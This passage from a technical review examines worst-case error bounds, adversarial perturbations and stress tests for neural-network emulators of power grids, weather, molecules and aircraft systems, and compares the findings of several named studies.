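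"Learning Optimal Power Flow: Worst-Case Guarantees for Neural Networks" gives guaranteed bounds on how far a neural network's predictions can exceed the power grid's limits, how far they can be from the optimal settings, and how much extra they can cost. Some of these bounds were about ten times as large as the worst case found by ordinary testing. The worst predictions occurred at the edge of the training range, and training on a wider range than the one being verified lowered the bounds.

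Their verification used a linear approximation of the grid, so the same mixed-integer program could include both the neural network and the correct solution. The full alternating-current (AC) equations contain products of voltages, which make the program much harder to solve. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) cites an earlier attempt on a 39-bus grid in which the solver could not determine the worst line overload within five hours.

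Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis took a simpler problem, an emulator of the power-flow equations themselves, without the search for the cheapest settings. For each output they bound

max over x of F(x) − F̂(x),

and repeat the calculation with the sign reversed to cover errors in the other direction. This is a bound on the emulator error itself, over the whole operating range. It is possible because F is an explicit quadratic formula that fits into the optimisation program.

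The exact program is still too hard to solve, so they replace it with an easier one that allows every real solution and some impossible ones. Its maximum can't be smaller than the true worst-case error, but it may be much larger. They then add constraints that remove impossible solutions, choosing the most useful ones at each step, until the bound is tight enough. On grids of 14 to 200 buses, the method often gave much tighter bounds than a leading commercial solver did on the exact program.

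A different kind of guarantee has since become feasible for larger grids. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, verified all the operating limits for emulators of grids with 57 to 793 buses. During training, they used linear bound propagation to calculate the worst possible violation of the limits and added it to the loss.

The choice of output affected whether the verifier could compute bounds. One of their designs predicts generator settings, and an iterative solver then computes the rest of the grid's state. The verifier can't carry bounds through that solver because it has no fixed formula. The other design predicts the voltage at every bus, from which short formulas give all currents and powers. To check one line, the verifier needs only the voltages at its two ends.

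Giraud and colleagues bound how far the predictions can break the grid's limits, not how far they can be from the correct solution. An emulator could stay within every limit and still produce expensive settings. But engineers often care most about the limits, which they can check without a simulator.

### From a bound on output to a bound on error

A bound on an emulator's output limits its error only if the tester also has a bound on the simulator's output. Suppose verification shows that the emulator's output stays between 4 and 6 for all admissible inputs, and physical reasoning shows that the simulator's stays between 3 and 6. The error is then at most 3.

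Bounding the simulator and emulator separately also ignores how they change together. If the simulator is F(x) = 10x and the emulator is F̂(x) = 10x + 0.1, the error is always 0.1. But each function has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the separate constants allow an error of up to 20.1 after a step of length 1. A useful bound has to treat the two functions together, as Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis did.

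The same method could in principle handle the plate, whose finite element equations are quadratic because they multiply stiffness values by displacements. But with 4,096 stiffness values, 4,096 displacements and a 21-layer network, the problem would be far larger than for a 200-bus grid.

For the optical operator, the correct output does not depend on the manufacturing tolerances, so a bound on the output also bounds the error. Roy and colleagues calculated such a bound for two models of flow through a porous material. They approximated each layer's response to the tolerances with a quadratic formula and added a limit on what the formula leaves out. The table compares the bound with the largest error they found at the same tolerances.

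| Tolerances, as a share of their full size | Bound ÷ largest error found |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5% | 1.01–1.09 |
| 1% | 2.03–2.46 |
| 3% | 127–160 |
| 100% | 600–850 million |

At the full tolerances, the bound is useless. Roy and colleagues could not tell how much of its growth came from the model's real response and how much from the method's overestimation. These figures assume exact arithmetic. When they allowed for rounding errors, the bound at 0.1% of the full tolerances was already 1.7–2.0 times the largest error found.

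## Whether emulators in use meet these inputs

Most emulators have no attacker, so the bad inputs that a search can find may not matter. If natural input errors are random, they should almost never point in a sensitive direction, because such directions are a tiny share of the total. The geometry supports this for the plate, where it takes about 7 billion draws of independent noise to produce a tenth of the largest change in a single output's error.

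The argument fails if the emulator has few inputs, if the input errors are not random, or if the program using the emulator chooses the emulator's inputs based on its output.

### Few inputs and biased instruments

An emulator with one input has only two directions, up and down, so random noise changes the input in the worse direction half the time. Methane has five atoms and therefore 15 coordinates, so a typical random displacement changes a single output by about a quarter as much as the worst displacement of the same size. For the plate, the fraction is a sixty-fourth.

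Measurement errors are often correlated. Suppose an emulator has one output, and its error rises by *a* for each unit of stiffness added at any of the plate's 4,096 points. Independent measurement errors of size 0.1 mostly cancel and typically change the emulator's error by 6.4*a*. An instrument that reads 0.1 too high everywhere changes it by 409.6*a*, the largest change that errors of this size can cause.

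A biased instrument doesn't always do harm. If its bias raised the emulator's error at half of the points and lowered it equally at the other half, it would have no net effect. But the instrument repeats the same perturbation in every measurement, so if that perturbation is in a harmful direction, taking more measurements doesn't help.

### One study of five fields

In *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) argued that this weakness is a general property of neural networks in science. In each of five fields, they compared one step of the fast gradient sign method with random noise of the same size. The third column of the table shows whether they reran the reference program at the perturbed input.

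| Field | Perturbation | New reference run? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | About 5% of 20 variables worldwide | No | The search raised the error, and random noise hardly did |
| Methane | About 1% of the atoms' coordinates | Yes | Both raised the error, the search by more |
| Airflow over a wing | 3% of the coordinates of surface points | No | Error mostly 10–20% after the search, mostly below 10% after noise |
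| Nuclear matter | Temperature, by 0.005 or 0.01 GeV | Unclear | The search was worse at most temperatures |
| Wireless | About 5% of the signal measurements | No simulator | The search cut the data rate from 2.2 to 1.6 megabits per second |

Only the methane test clearly measures emulator error. The emulator predicts the molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms, and Zhang and colleagues recalculated both with a quantum-mechanical program at every perturbed position. Random noise also visibly reduced the emulator's accuracy in this test, as one would expect with 15 coordinates and only 160 training examples.

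The weather test altered the state at every step of the forecast and compared the result with the recorded weather. A physics-based model might also have drifted from the record under the same changes. The problem with the airflow test is more basic because the network's input coordinates specify where to predict the pressure, so shifting a point changes the correct pressure. The neural network in the wireless test chooses which antenna beam a phone should use, so it isn't an emulator.

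The nuclear-matter network has a single input, the temperature, and predicts the pressure of matter so hot that protons and neutrons break up. At 0.24 GeV (physicists give such temperatures in units of energy), random noise increased the error more than the gradient step did. This can happen because the gradient shows only which way the error starts to rise. For example, the error might be 1 at the original temperature, rise slowly to 1.2 after a full step up, and dip before climbing to 3 after a full step down. The gradient step goes up and gives 1.2. Random noise goes each way half the time, so its average error, the measure Zhang and colleagues used, is 2.1.

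### Optimisers that exploit emulator error

An engineer who uses an emulator to find the best design doesn't draw inputs at random. Suppose the optimiser wants to minimise a single output, and let E = F̂ − F be the emulator error. The optimiser can only follow the emulator's gradient, ∇F̂ = ∇F + ∇E. A small step against it, of size η, changes the error by

−η(∇E·∇F + ‖∇E‖²).

The second term always lowers the emulator's prediction relative to the simulator's. ∇F is almost zero near the simulator's minimum, so the second term dominates there and the optimiser follows the error gradient. The error shrinks at first if the emulator's prediction starts too high, but grows from the first step if it starts too low. In that second case, the optimiser returns a design that looks better than it is.

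Cubuk and Schoenholz analyzed this question for simulated atoms in *Adversarial Forces of Physical Models* (2020). The force on an atom is the downhill slope of the energy, so a simulation that moves atoms along the forces from an energy emulator follows the emulator's gradient. Atoms are usually close to an energy minimum, where the true forces are small, so much of the emulated force can be error.

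They trained a network to predict the energy of silica, with 50 to 100 atoms. They calculated the correct energies with a standard formula that has 12 adjustable parameters and is quick to evaluate for any arrangement of the atoms. The table gives the network's error, in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, after distortions of equal size in two kinds of direction.

| Size of distortion | Error after a random distortion | Error after a distortion towards growing error |
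|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 15.4 |
| 0.3 | 5.9 | 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 42.0 |

They then used the emulator to find a low-energy arrangement, as chemists do when they look for a stable structure. They moved the atoms along the emulated forces for 30 steps and recalculated the correct energy after each one. The error grew to more than five times its held-out value, a far larger rise than any of the random distortions had caused, even though nobody had searched for a bad input. This directly measures an optimiser exploiting emulator error, although for only one material and one network.

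The effect of the first step depended on its direction, as the formula predicts. One step often more than doubled the error where the emulated force pointed towards growing error, and usually reduced it where the force pointed the other way.

The evidence is weaker for simulations of atoms in motion. A vibrating atom moves against the force about as often as with it, so the error doesn't necessarily build up as it does in a steady descent. Cubuk and Schoenholz measured the descent and single steps, but not long simulations of motion.

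The problem isn't limited to neural networks. The forces from the 12-parameter formula itself also tended to line up with the direction in which its error, measured against quantum-mechanical calculations, changed fastest. Training on forces as well as energies can reduce the problem. A network trained on energies alone had forces closely aligned with the direction in which its error changed fastest, while a network also trained on the correct forces was much less affected, except close to energy minima. Training on forces is a form of the derivative-informed training described earlier.

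### Fitting inputs to observations

Parameter fitting has the same weakness, as Yao and colleagues showed with inverse problems. Weather forecasters use a version called data assimilation, which estimates the current state of the atmosphere by balancing agreement with the observations against closeness to a recent short forecast. If an emulator links the state to later observations, the optimiser follows the emulator's gradient.

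The penalty for moving away from the forecast gives little protection against sensitive directions. Suppose the emulator's temperature for tomorrow is 2 degrees too low. In an ordinary direction, where the output changes by as much as the input, the optimiser has to change today's state by 2 units to remove the mismatch. In a false sensitive direction, where the output changes a thousand times as much, 0.002 units are enough. The penalty usually grows with the square of the change, so the false correction has a penalty a million times smaller. The optimiser will therefore make the false correction even if the real cause of the mismatch is elsewhere.

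### Outputs that become inputs

Many emulators predict a short step ahead, and a longer forecast feeds each output back in as the next input. The emulator then perturbs its own inputs. *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* gives a bound on the result. Suppose one step is never wrong by more than ε, and one step of the emulator stretches the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of L. After m steps, the error is at most

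ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵐ⁻¹).

With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, this is 0.10 if L is 0.9, 0.50 if L is 1, and 11.6 if L is 1.1.

Repeated steps also weaken the claim that random errors miss the sensitive direction. Suppose each step multiplies an error by 1.1 in one direction and leaves it unchanged in all the others. In 4,096 dimensions, a random error typically has a component in the growing direction about 1/64 as long as the whole error. After 44 steps, that component is about as long as the whole initial error. A chaotic simulator also amplifies small errors, and correctly, so a tester still has to compare the emulator's error growth with the simulator's. But in the climate-convection case, where feedback made the coupled simulations crash, the network's response was wrong.

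The same study's stress tests imitate ordinary changes in use. The table gives selected average ratios of each test's worst error to the held-out error.

| Equation and test | Fourier neural operator | DeepONet | Convolutional neural operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, small input perturbation | 11.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Poisson, different grid | 18.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Schrödinger (waves), stronger nonlinearity | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
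| Black–Scholes (option prices), new type of payoff | 6.3 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow), longer forecast | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (chaotic waves), longer forecast | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Small input perturbations were harmless for four of the five equations, with ratios between 0.91 and 1.05 for every type of model. The harmlessness argument predicts this for perturbations that nobody has optimised. Changing the conditions reduced accuracy much more. An option-price emulator applied to a new type of contract can be twelve times less accurate than on its held-out test, even if nobody has searched for inputs that make it fail.

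The apparent exception, a ratio of 11.2 for the Poisson equation, is hard to interpret. The Fourier neural operator had the lowest held-out error on all five equations, so the same added error gives it a larger ratio than the other models. The study also doesn't report whether the solver was rerun at the perturbed inputs. If the original solution remained the reference, a real change in the solution would count as error and inflate the ratio most for the most accurate model.

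For all three types of model, the error roughly tripled in longer forecasts of fluid flow. Accuracy over one step was also a poor predictor of stability over many steps. On the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the Fourier neural operator was the most accurate over short forecasts but deteriorated the most over longer ones.

### Weather emulators that respond too strongly

GenCast, a Google weather model trained on decades of past weather, generates several possible forecasts from the same starting state. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025), Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck searched for small changes to that state that would make GenCast falsely forecast extreme weather two days ahead.

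A weather state in GenCast has more than 5 million values. The search limited the change to each variable to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, the difference between a short forecast and the state forecasters estimate once the observations arrive. The changes also had to average zero over the globe. GenCast takes 40 steps to turn random noise into a forecast, too many to differentiate through, so the search made 50 gradient updates using a two-step approximation.

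The search was run on forecasts for 100 populated places, each on a random date in 2022. At the full budget, it raised the forecast wind speed by 30.7 metres per second on average, the temperature by 24.6 °C, and the rainfall by 221 mm in 12 hours. With a third of the budget, the average temperature or wind forecast already counted as extreme. The search could also hide real events. It removed Cyclone Amphan's rain from the forecast for the coast and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted path away from New Orleans.

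These figures measure how much GenCast's output changed, not how much of that change was error. A physics-based model started from the altered state would also have given a somewhat different forecast, because small changes grow in the real atmosphere. That growth is hard to reconcile with a rise of 25 °C within two days, so most of the rise is probably error, but only running a physics-based model from the same altered state could show how much.

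Ordinary noise is very unlikely to reproduce these changes, because the search tuned them across millions of values. Imgrund and colleagues studied deliberate tampering, and estimated that an intruder who controlled one satellite could make changes of this size. However, they altered the starting state directly. In practice, data assimilation would first combine the satellite's readings with those from many other sources, which could blur a finely tuned pattern.

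### Weather emulators that respond too weakly

Other experiments found the opposite fault, too little sensitivity to small input changes. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow extremely fast inside storms and then spread to larger scales, which limits forecasts to about two weeks however good the starting data are. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran an early AI weather model, Pangu-Weather, from several starting states that differed very slightly. The differences grew slowly and showed no sign of the butterfly effect.

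In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig repeated the test with six AI models, including GenCast. They took five realistic samples of the uncertainty in the starting state and shrank them to 0.1% of their usual size. In a physics-based model with a 2.5 km grid, the energy of the differences in wind grew about 100,000-fold within 12 hours. The AI models Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no such rapid growth.

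Some of the other models, including GenCast, did show faster growth at first, but it came from rounding errors on graphics processors, not from storms. Two of these models lost their fast growth completely when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors. None of the six reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) reports a similar result for four recent models that produce a range of forecasts. Errors spread to larger scales as they should, but the models had difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth of very small errors.

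A tester who measured only output change would call such a model robust, like the constant emulator described earlier.

The same model can respond too weakly to most perturbations and far too strongly to a few. Suppose a simulator multiplies every perturbation by 10, while an emulator with 5 million inputs multiplies a perturbation by 1,000 in one direction and by 1 in every other. A random perturbation then typically grows by a factor of 1.1 in the emulator instead of 10, but a search finds the one direction in which the emulator responds 100 times too strongly. The two weather experiments also measured different things. Selz and Craig averaged wind differences over the globe, whereas Imgrund and colleagues looked at the forecast for one place, which hardly affects a global average.

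*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced the weak response to training data that leave out small, fast processes. The team tested this on a simple set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, training 12 networks of the same design with different time steps, some on the slow variables alone and some on all of them. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data showed rapid growth much like the simulator's, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate.

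Pangu-Weather follows the same pattern. It consists of four networks with different time steps. The 24-hour network gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days and lacks the butterfly effect. Small errors grow rapidly in the 1-hour network, much as in the butterfly effect, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. The weak response therefore seems to be part of why these models forecast well, since a model that damps small errors also damps errors in its starting state.

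Most AI weather models learn from reconstructions of past weather, so no simulator defines the correct response to an altered state. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks on the output of PlaSim, a simplified climate model that does define one. Tiny perturbations grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in PlaSim but not in the networks, so this mismatch is emulator error in the strict sense. The result also counts against an explanation that Selz and Craig favour, that the reconstructions contain errors much larger than the tiny perturbations, because PlaSim's output has no such errors.

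The missing response seems to do no harm to everyday forecasts at present. Selz and Craig note that real errors in the starting state are about a thousand times larger than the ones they tested. Errors of that size grow directly at large scales, and after two days all the AI models showed about the same growth rate as the physics-based one. Possible exceptions include heavy thunderstorms over North America, where small-scale growth may matter more. The fault is more serious for scientists who use these models to study the limits of prediction, because several of the models imply there is no limit.

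### Physical rules in place of a simulator

When nobody can run a simulator at the perturbed input, known physics can sometimes reveal an error. Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh (2022), in *Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation*, tested two networks trained on flight-test data rather than simulator output. One predicts an aircraft's angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) from its speed, weight, and flap and slat settings. The other predicts the temperature of a heated wing's surface from eight inputs.

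Engineers supplied rules for which way the prediction should move when the inputs change. For example, a lighter aircraft that flies faster needs a smaller angle of attack. A test starts from a real flight, changes the inputs as a rule describes, and checks that the prediction moves the right way, within a tolerance for noise. The changed inputs must describe conditions that the aircraft could meet.

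A broken rule gives a lower bound on the error. If the correct output can't fall but the network's output falls by v, the network's error differs by at least v between the two inputs. The error is therefore at least v/2 in size at one of them. The test can't detect a response that has the right direction but the wrong size.

Ben Braiek and colleagues compared random sampling with two search algorithms. In particle swarm optimisation, each candidate moves towards both the best input it has found and the best found by any candidate. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates the best candidates. Each method generated about 100,000 inputs around held-out flights. The table gives the average number of distinct inputs that broke a rule.

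| Network | Random | Particle swarm | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | 340 | 2,828 | 209 |
| Wing temperature | 9 | 400 | 12 |

The budgets were equal, so the swarm's advantage is real. The genetic algorithm, however, did worse than random sampling on the first network and about the same on the second, so a search isn't automatically better. The counts don't show how many separate faults each method found. The swarm kept returning to the same places, and 82% of the violations it found for the wing-temperature network were exact repeats, which the researchers removed before counting.

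Random sampling was enough to reveal a problem with the angle-of-attack network. Only 31% of the random inputs described possible flights, but about one in 90 of those produced a rule violation, so 300 valid draws would have had a 96% chance of including at least one. An aircraft in normal service could meet such inputs without any attacker or optimiser. For the wing-temperature network, the violation rate was about one in 10,000.

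Retraining on the violations reduced violations on held-out flights by 78–85% for the angle-of-attack network and by at least 99% for the other network. But retraining on the swarm's violations also doubled the angle-of-attack network's average error, from 0.5° to 1.0°. The engineers who worked with Ben Braiek and colleagues argued that a network with an error of 1° that follows the rules can be more useful than one with an error of 0.5° that often breaks them.
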